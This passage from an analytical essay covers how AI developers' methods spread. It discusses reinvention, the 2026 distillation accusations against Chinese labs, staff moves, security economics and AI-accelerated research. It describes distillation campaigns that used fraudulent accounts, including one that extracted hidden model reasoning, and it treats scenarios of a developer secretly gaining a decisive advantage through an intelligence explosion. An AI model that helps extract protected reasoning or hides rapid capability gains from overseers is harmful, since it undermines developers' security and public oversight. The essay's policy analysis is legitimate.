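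*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, the words and parts of words in its training text. For a given *C*, a developer who doubles the size of the model can afford only half as much text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers had advised putting most of any extra computing power into larger models. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a different answer in March 2022. It found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, at about twenty tokens per parameter.

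DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Training the two models took similar amounts of computation, but Chinchilla performed better and took much less computation to run.

According to Buck and Anders, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew these laws when DeepMind published them. They don't say how long the two companies had known, or how each came to know. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic in 2021, so they may have taken the result with them or found it after they left. Nobody has suggested that DeepMind got the laws from either company. If Buck and Anders are right, this was a fairly pure case of independent reinvention, since neither company had announced anything that could have served as a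 hint.

DeepMind then published its result, which ended the secret for everybody, including developers who might not have found the laws for years. The Stanford cryptographers had ended GCHQ's secret the same way, by reinventing what it had kept hidden and choosing to publish.

### The distillation disputes of 2026

OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek was one of several. American developers and officials spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese companies of distillation (training on another model's outputs) on a very large scale. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported it by April. Developers routinely distil their own models, but these disputes are about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms, often through false accounts.

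The most detailed public accusation is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, a third Chinese developer, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. Anthropic said it had identified them from internet addresses, payment patterns and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

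In June Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of using about 25,000 more fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from SCSP, an American think tank that works on competition with China, gives 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's figures for all four companies total about 45 million exchanges.

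| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 exchanges with Claude |
| February | Anthropic | Moonshot | More than 3.4 million exchanges |
| February | Anthropic | MiniMax | More than 13 million exchanges |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges |
| July | White House | Moonshot | Distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 |
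| September | NSA, CISA and FBI | Six Chinese developers | Billions of tokens from American models since late 2024 |
| September | OpenAI | People working for Moonshot | Extracting hidden reasoning from its models |

The sharpest argument was about Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot released on 16 July. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American technology on an industrial scale. Officials said Moonshot had copied Fable, Anthropic's newest model. The Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, said that week that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's.

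Moonshot had already denied the accusation. Li (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, told journalists on 21 July that K3's improvement came from original changes to the model's architecture. One of these, a new way of passing information between layers, had attracted attention when Moonshot published a technical report on it in March. Fable was not yet public then, so the report is useful evidence for Moonshot's account. Li also reports that Dean Ball, an OpenAI official who attacked Moonshot for releasing K3's weights, conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance.

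China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless and said that many American companies distil Chinese models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* and points out that the ministry rejected the charge while also arguing that distillation is common in both countries. The ministry gave no evidence that Moonshot had not used distillation.

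A stronger objection is the timing. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, noted that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 about two weeks later, and joked that Moonshot must have set a world record by training a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes him and researchers who complained that the officials had given no evidence.

Xian's joke doesn't quite answer the charge. Distillation usually comes after the long first stage of training, so Moonshot could have had K3 nearly ready and then added data from Fable. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained open models, gives a better answer in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He explains that examples from another model go in at the start of a long process of refinement, so he thinks Fable probably came too late to affect K3, though it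 could help later models.

Others still think Fable contributed to K3. The three American agencies say Moonshot took significant data from Fable, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks Moonshot clearly distilled Claude and probably used Fable for much of that distillation. But he adds that distillation falls far short of fully explaining K3, and that K3's preliminary score on a broad index of AI ability falls exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. A large contribution from Fable should have put K3 above the trend. But the trend could depend on earlier distillation, so the score is evidence only against Fable having helped K3 more than distillation helped earlier models.

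The last accusation of the series came on 30 September, when OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract what it called protected reasoning, the record a model keeps while working through a task, which customers don't normally see. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July and counted 15,000 such users by 28 July, when it stopped the campaign. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence for that. Most of the activity came after K3's release, so it would explain very little about K3 even if OpenAI was right about who was responsible.

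### Why distillation copies behaviour more than method

In the original, technical form of distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next word. If the teacher gives "Paris" a 90% probability and "Lyon" 4%, the student learns both numbers. A company that sells access to a model normally provides the text but not the full probabilities. A rival therefore has to collect questions and answers and train its own model to predict the answers, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects.

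The student picks up the teacher's habits this way, such as how it breaks up a problem or when it searches the web. It can even pick up the teacher's name, which is why, Lambert explains, some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude. But the answers don't reveal which texts the teacher was trained on, which practice problems it attempted or how its developers scored the attempts. To improve on the teacher, a rival would need its own versions of all these.

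Reinforcement learning is particularly hard to copy from outside because a model learns by making its own attempts and finding out which ones work. Another model's attempts can show it a good solution, but not which of its own habits lead to mistakes. Producing the attempts also takes most of the computation, and Interconnects notes that a developer cannot replace them with another model's. Lambert argues that distillation has become less important as reinforcement learning has taken up more of the training.

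Besides imitating the teacher model, a rival can use it to do some of the training work. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and that distillers sometimes collect large numbers of new tasks to train their models on. Lambert doubts that this has had much effect, because the numbers were small, grading by another model is unreliable, and using the strongest models this way costs too much.

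The volume of copying is weak evidence of its benefit. NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a company might send millions of requests for a small gain if requests are cheap. Interconnects estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is a substantial amount, since Olmo 3, a fully open American model, used about 20 billion tokens at the comparable stage of its training. On the same assumption, DeepSeek got at most about 4 billion, which Interconnects considers too little to matter much.

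More data from a better teacher doesn't always help, either. Lambert reports that developers of open reasoning models have struggled to benefit from the strongest teachers, and that a smaller model is often the best teacher. Beren agrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that outputs from leading models give a rival a quick start in reasoning, but thinks that Chinese developers would not slow down massively without them. Both writers may underestimate how much a quick start is worth in a field where a few months is a large lead. Still, their account of how rivals gain from these outputs is more convincing than an argument based on the number of requests.

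Distillation is still closest to reverse engineering, even when the rival uses a false account. Extracting hidden reasoning is closer to theft, because the developer deliberately withheld it. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that neither Chinese nor American law clearly defines distillation. In July Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft signed a letter asking American policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised copying.

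Distillation can shorten a developer's lead without ending its secret. Someone who collects enough of a model's answers can build another model that gives similar ones, and may still not know how the developer trained the original.

### People who change employers

Employees who leave a developer also take its methods with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. In mid-2025 Meta hired several OpenAI researchers who had worked on reasoning models, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. DeepSeek had published its paper on R1, its own reasoning model, about five months earlier. If Altman's figure is right, Meta was willing to pay a great deal for something it could not get from the paper, probably skill such as knowing which experiments to try first and why a long training run is going wrong. Vienna's porcelain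 factory hired Meissen's kiln master for the same kind of skill.

An employee who changes companies can also take documents, which is theft. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of copying confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. Most transfers of secrets would be harder to prove. California, where many of the leading developers are based, generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and researchers who move remember what failed at their last company.

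Information can spread without anyone changing jobs. Buck and Anders write that some AI companies are good at following rumours about their competitors, and that researchers at these companies occasionally tell outsiders things that sound like important secrets. Casual talk can reveal an idea but is unlikely to include a whole recipe.

This route probably matters more among American companies than between the United States and China. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power, and that the vast majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A single returning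 expert could still bring home an important idea, but no one has shown that DeepSeek learned to train reasoning models this way.

### How much is still secret

If a developer's methods account for only a small part of its success, it matters less how those methods get out. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure that part in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and an estimate of the computing power used to train it.

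They then split each score into four parts:

log-odds of a correct answer = computing power + date + company + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The date term measures progress that all developers share, and the company term measures how much better one developer does than others with the same computing power at the same time. Ten times as much computing power raised the log-odds by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% of questions right to about 69%. If a company's models had log-odds 0.79 higher than expected, its methods would help as much as having ten times the computing power.

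Mertens and colleagues found that which company built a model explained between 14% and 34% of the differences in performance, depending on which models they included. So developers do have useful methods that others lack. Among the best models, though, computing power mattered most, accounting for 77% of the top model's performance in the first part of the period and 88% in the last. Methods mattered more for small, cheap models. Among major developers, the computing power needed to reach one fairly low score fell by a factor of 50.

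These figures are an imperfect measure of secrecy because the company term covers everything a developer does differently, including learning from other companies' models. Microsoft had by far the largest advantage, equal to about 60 times the computing power of a typical small developer. Some of that apparent secret was distillation, since Microsoft had trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek had an advantage of only 2.3 times, despite its reputation for efficiency.

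The comparison of the best models also has two weaknesses. It starts with Meta's Llama 2, although OpenAI had already released a better model, GPT-4, in March 2023. GPT-4 used much more computing power, so starting from it would have shown less growth in computing power afterward. The data also end in March 2025, so they cover only the first few months of reasoning models, the clearest recent example of a secret method that changed what the best models could do.

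The study also found that, even after adjusting for date and computing power, some models were about 41 times as efficient as others from the same developer. Part of this gap exists because the models were built for different purposes. The gap may also mean that developers cannot reliably repeat their own best work, in which case a stolen recipe would not guarantee a good result.

Buck and Anders took a more personal approach. Buck, who wrote the first draft, asked himself how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful to him as a job at a leading AI company. For both, he counted only information that would help make AI go well. He guessed 2.5 months, which was close to the median answer of the AI company employees he had asked.

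That figure doesn't mean that secrets last 2.5 months. Buck already hears many rumours, so an ordinary outsider would be further behind insiders, and he gives most weight to what companies know about making models safe. He considers training methods the least important kind of inside knowledge for his purposes, while a rival company would probably put them first. There are also large exceptions to the average, such as OpenAI's reasoning method, which the company kept secret for four times as long. Buck expects insiders' advantage to shrink while competition forces companies to release models quickly, and to grow if one company gets far enough ahead to keep its best models to itself.

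The gap between the best closed models and the best open ones, whose weights anyone can download, gives another estimate of how long advantages last. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests, SCSP puts Fable at 163 and Kimi K3, an open model, at 158. SCSP's chart puts the leading American model at about 142 in January 2025, so the top American score rose by about 21 points in the eighteen months before Fable went public, or a little over one point a month. At that rate, the five-point gap equals about four months of progress.

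| Date | American lead over the best Chinese model, in index points |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | About 26 |
| January 2025 (R1) | About 3 |
| November 2025 | About 9 |
| July 2026 (Kimi K3) | 5 |

The gap may be longer than four months. Zvi thinks that K3 does better on tests than in practical use, and Axios reports that British and American government testers found it significantly worse than other frontier models at cyber tasks. The gap also differs from one skill to another and can close quickly. By the end of September, Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, rivalled its own Claude Mythos at hacking (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

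The gap between models is also a poor measure of the gap between methods. Buck and Anders point out that open developers probably distilled closed models a good deal, so their methods may be further behind than their models. However, Chinese developers have less computing power than their American rivals, so one that comes within four months of the leader may know nearly as much as the leader does, or more in some areas.

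## What reinvention implies for a leading AI developer

A leading developer whose nearest rivals are only about four months behind might wonder how much it gains by guarding its methods. The argument that it gains little has four steps:

1. Long-held technology secrets end mainly because rivals reinvent them.
2. The more capable groups are searching, the sooner one of them succeeds.
3. Many capable groups are working on AI.
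4. So even perfect security would not keep an algorithmic insight exclusive for long.

History only partly supports the first step. Of the nine long-held secrets for which we know clearly how they ended, four ended by reinvention. Long-held secrets are also a poor guide to new ones, because secrets that leak easily rarely last long enough to be counted as long-held.

Having more rivals shortens the wait until one of them reinvents a given secret, but it may barely reduce the leader's lead over each rival. Suppose a leader has 100 secret insights, and each of ten rivals reinvents any given one at a rate of 10% a year. On average, some rival finds a given insight after one year. In that year, each rival finds only about ten of the 100, so the leader is still about 90 ahead of each. If the rivals published everything they found, each would have about 63. Whether rivals publish, as DeepMind did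 with the Chinchilla scaling laws and DeepSeek did with its method for training R1, can therefore matter as much as how many there are.

It is also debatable whether AI has many capable searchers. Thousands of researchers could think of a new training method, but few companies can afford to test one on the largest models. Those companies read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so ten of them may make far fewer than ten independent attempts. But the company with the secret found it by thinking in much the same way, so its rivals are probably looking in the right place.

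Even if every insight gets out quickly, the leader can stay ahead by finding more:

insights held = insights found per year × years each stays exclusive

A leader that finds twelve insights a year and keeps each secret for six months has six secret insights at any time. If each one cuts the computing power needed for a given result by 10%, six together cut it by 47%. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, the six insights are worth about seven months of progress. Rivals have secrets too, and a rival with three would halve this advantage.

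### What security buys

If *r* is the yearly rate of reinvention and *t* the yearly rate of theft, a secret lasts 1/(*r* + *t*) years on average, or 1/*r* years without theft. Perfect security therefore adds this many years:

1/*r* − 1/(*r* + *t*)

These rates can be greater than one. A rate of 2 a year means an average wait of six months. If *r* is 2 and *t* is 1, perfect security adds two months to the average wait. If *r* is 0.1 and *t* is still 1, it adds about nine years.

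No developer has perfect security, so the table also shows the average life of an insight if security stops only some of the theft, starting from a theft rate of 1 a year.

| Reinvention rate per year | No extra security | Half of theft stopped | 90% stopped | All stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 months | 20 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 8 months | 12 months | 20 months | 2 years |
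| 2 | 4 months | 4.8 months | 5.7 months | 6 months |

If rivals would need ten years to find an insight, stopping half of the theft keeps it secret only nine months longer. More than half of the possible benefit comes from stopping the last tenth of the theft. Good but imperfect security therefore achieves much less than one might expect for the insights most worth protecting.

Nobody has measured *r* for AI. OpenAI kept its method for training reasoning models secret for ten months before it announced o1, and no rival is known to have found it in that time. The chance of that would have been 92% if *r* were 0.1, and still 5% if *r* were 3.6, so this one case is compatible with every row of the table.

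Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate *r* either. They leave developers to judge how likely independent discovery is, and focus on how insights leak and what it would take to prevent leaks. They list 44 ways an outsider could get an insight, including exploiting unpatched software, bribery and seduction. RAND's earlier study of model weights did not include six of these, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder and coaxing information from an employee in conversation.

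Twenty experts asked in 2025 how an AI developer's secrets could get out worried most about human sources, including employees who let something slip at a conference or a party. They thought even an amateur with a budget of $1,000 could use some routes, such as exposed passwords and former employees. Even the most valuable insights can be easy to steal. The basic idea of the transformer, the design behind most large language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

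The report describes five levels of protection. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice, and the third adds formal compartments and closer monitoring of staff. The fourth is meant to stop most operations by leading state agencies that involve about 100 people for a year and up to $10 million. It includes shielding rooms against radio signals, restricting foreign travel and requiring employees to report their relationships. The fifth is for an operation of about 1,000 people with up to $1 billion. Under it, nobody may work in more than one of the most secret compartments or work on insights from home, and staff may have to live on site. Some of the buildings and staff checks would take years to arrange.

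Such measures also slow research down. Suppose again that a leader finds twelve insights a year, with *r* at 2 and *t* at 1. Without extra security, it keeps each secret for four months and has four at a time. With perfect security, it keeps each for six months, but if researchers who can't talk freely find only eight a year, it still has four. In this case, perfect security is worthwhile only if it reduces the developer's research output by less than a third. If *r* is 0.1, the same loss of output is easily worth accepting, because the leader would have 80 insights instead of 11.

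The formula treats theft and reinvention as separate, but a leak too vague to count as theft can make reinvention much faster. If a rumour raises *r* from 0.5 to 4, the average wait for a rival to find the answer falls from two years to three months. A historian would call this prompted reinvention, even though better security might have prevented the rumour. Security can therefore be worth more than the formula suggests when a secret's existence is unknown. But a developer that sells the result has to reveal that it exists, as OpenAI did with o1.

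### Computing power and model weights

A rival that reinvents an insight still needs the computing power to use it. Mertens and colleagues found that computing power accounted for most of the performance of the best models. If a rival has a tenth of the leader's computing power, it needs methods ten times as efficient to match the leader. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has historically halved every eight months. At that pace, a tenfold gain in efficiency would take about 27 months, even if the leader made no progress in that time.

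A developer that leads because it has more computing power stays ahead even when its ideas spread. This is a good objection to the idea that reinvention would quickly erase a lead, but it also makes secrecy less important. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a thief without enough computing power could sell an insight to someone who has it.

The leader can even benefit when ideas spread. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, who study computing power and AI policy, write that more efficient training lets more developers train a model of a given quality and also lets each developer build a better model than before. Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power and a rival has ten, and someone publishes a method that makes each unit twice as useful. The leader can now do what used to take 200 units, and the rival can do what used to take 20. The leader still has ten times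 the rival's effective computing power and will probably reach new abilities first.

If the leader had kept the method to itself, though, it would have been twenty times ahead. If 20 units are enough for a rival to build a model that helps people make weapons, the leader's continued advantage may be little comfort.

Even if rivals will eventually reinvent its methods, a developer still has reason to secure its model weights, because stolen weights are useful to a rival until it has trained an equally good model of its own. If the rival would need four months from the day the developer finishes training, stealing the weights that day saves it four months, and stealing them three months later saves it one.

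Weights are also easier to protect, because a developer can keep them on a few servers, while insights are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat security for weights as the foundation and add measures for insights. They also note that weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them. A thief who steals a model that can do AI research could use it to reinvent the developer's other secrets.

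### When a few months might be enough

Four months is a short lead at today's pace, but it could matter a great deal if AI made AI research much faster. In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way, even if progress was gradual and many groups took part. In his scenario, the leader would start a year ahead, and leaks and spies might reduce that to six months. He didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research, because they would still depend on people and human institutions.

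But reinvention is research, so it would speed up too. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and *t* is 1, and everyone's research becomes ten times as fast while theft stays the same. The average life of a secret falls from eight months to two, and the time that perfect security would add falls from 16 months to 12 days. The share of secrets ended by reinvention rises from a third to 83%.

Two months at ten times the speed bring as much progress as 20 months did before, so measured by progress, the secret lasts longer than the original eight months. This supports Kokotajlo's point about spies. But even without theft, reinvention would end the secret after as much progress as took two years at the old pace, just as it would have before the speed-up.

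Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that a key part of his argument was "importantly flawed". He still thought that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, but he saw a strong force working against this when many groups share in the progress.

Kokotajlo noted in his original essay that leads of about a year are normal today, and he assumed that they could last even when progress became much faster. Suppose a leader is a year ahead and made twelve advances in that year. If everyone then becomes ten times as fast, rivals can make the same twelve advances in about five weeks. The leader is still twelve advances ahead, but to get closer to dominating its rivals, it has to speed up sooner or by more than they do.

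Some people in AI safety worry that a leading developer could keep an intelligence explosion secret, meaning a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. AI workers could replace most of the researchers who would otherwise know about it. These workers would have no friends at other companies, and the developer could monitor everything they wrote and erase their memories. If every human insider is equally likely to talk, cutting their number from 1,000 to 50 makes a leak roughly twenty times less likely.

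A leading AI developer would find it difficult to keep its progress secret. It would need enormous data centres, which satellites can photograph, and money from customers or investors who would want to see results. Foreign spies would be very interested in its work, and an employee might warn the public. The company could avoid some of these problems by selling weaker models and using its best ones only internally. It might also have strong reasons to try to keep the secret, since an announcement could make rivals race harder or lead the government to step in.

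AI workers can also leak secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access could show employees information from compartments they are not supposed to see. A thief who copied the AI workers' weights would also have the same skilled AI workers as the company.

### Whether AI researchers speed up reinvention

Some of the best evidence on this comes from mathematics. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s, and OpenAI released its own proof later that day. The problem is about two quantities that one can calculate from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, they are:

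determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

Computers can calculate the determinant of a large grid quickly, but nobody has found a fast way to calculate the permanent. The new proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the grid's size. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists, called this the most important result of the year in its field, "for now".

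OpenAI and Anthropic released their proofs that VP ≠ VNP about four hours apart, as 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. A Czech news item, miho's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, describes the proofs as independent work. After a first look, Aaronson (2026) thought the techniques seemed similar, as he writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both proofs compress the calculation in some way and then use diagonalization, an old method of constructing something that differs from every item on a list.

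The results differ, though. For an *n* × *n* grid, the proofs show that one needs at least this many steps, where *c* is a positive constant that need not be the same in both:

Anthropic: 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3))

OpenAI: 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(5/4))

Anthropic's result is stronger, because 4/3 is greater than 5/4. Someone who had copied Anthropic's proof would have had little reason to publish a weaker result. 张 adds that the proofs differ in some key steps, and both companies supplied computer-checkable versions. Four hours would have been very little time to change those steps in a copied proof and prepare a computer-checkable version.

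The proofs are therefore probably independent, but the decisions to look for them may not have been. OpenAI could have heard that Anthropic was close. It could also have had its proof for weeks and released it only when Anthropic's appeared. So the four-hour gap between the releases is weak evidence of how long the first company could have kept the result exclusive.

A month earlier, the same two companies had each disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. This time OpenAI announced its proof first and Anthropic released its paper afterwards, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The announcement may have prompted Anthropic to look for a proof, or to publish one it already had.

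Researchers who use the same AI model can also make the same discovery. Scientific American describes two papers on the same open question, submitted on the same day. Both credited OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. An author of each paper had heard the question at the same institute earlier that month. The answer was effectively available to anyone who could ask the model the question, so it's doubtful whether the second paper counts as a separate discovery. If AI developers all used similar systems to choose their next experiments, they might reinvent each other's methods in the same way.

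AI also lets a company act quickly on a rumour. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a major proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI said it had started a week earlier, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It ran a new internal model on the remaining problems, using roughly 10,000 agents at a cost of "millions of dollars".

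The mathematician Terence Tao warned that month that a mere rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a huge AI-driven effort to solve it first. A rumour also prompted Tartaglia to search for the rule for cubic equations, but he had to find it by himself. Hints are therefore more dangerous to a developer with a secret than they used to be.

Tao was also concerned that researchers would stop sharing promising ideas. If they do, rivals will have less public knowledge to work with, which would slow reinvention down again.

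AI developers will probably reinvent each other's training methods more slowly than mathematicians reinvent proofs. Anyone can read the statement of a famous open problem, and a computer can check a proof cheaply. But a developer may not know which problem its rival has solved, or even that the problem existed. It may also need a long and expensive experiment to find out whether a new training method works.

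### When only one developer can search

The pairs of proofs came from two companies with similarly powerful systems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems in a single night in October 2026. Some are dated about two weeks earlier. OpenAI published these results, but a company could find hundreds of improvements to AI training in much the same way and keep them all secret.

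How many of OpenAI's 372 results a rival would find depends on how much the two systems' successes overlap. OpenAI's system solved less than 10% of the problems it tried, so it must have tried more than 3,700. If a rival's system solved a random 10% of the same problems, it would find about 37 of the 372 results. If both systems solved whichever problems were easiest for AI, it would find nearly all of them. The two pairs of proofs suggest that the overlap is well above chance, but both companies had good reason to try those famous problems, and nobody knows how often only one company succeeded.

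A rival with weaker systems may at first have no chance of reinventing an insight. If only the leader's newest system can find the insight and rivals are four months behind, *r* is close to zero for four months and then rises sharply. The leader would keep the insight for about four months plus the time rivals need to search, unless someone steals it. With a theft rate of 1 a year, the chance of theft within four months is 28%. Better security can remove that risk, but rivals could still build a system that is just as good.

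The leader may be able to use those four months to get further ahead. If its insights let it make progress 20% faster than its rivals, a lead of four months grows to more than six in a year. If it moves twice as fast, the lead grows to sixteen months. Rivals might then still reinvent each insight, but too late to catch up.

If a company kept its most capable models for its own research, outsiders might not notice it pulling away from its rivals, because the gap between released models could stay at four months. Axios reported that OpenAI described the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof as "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra.
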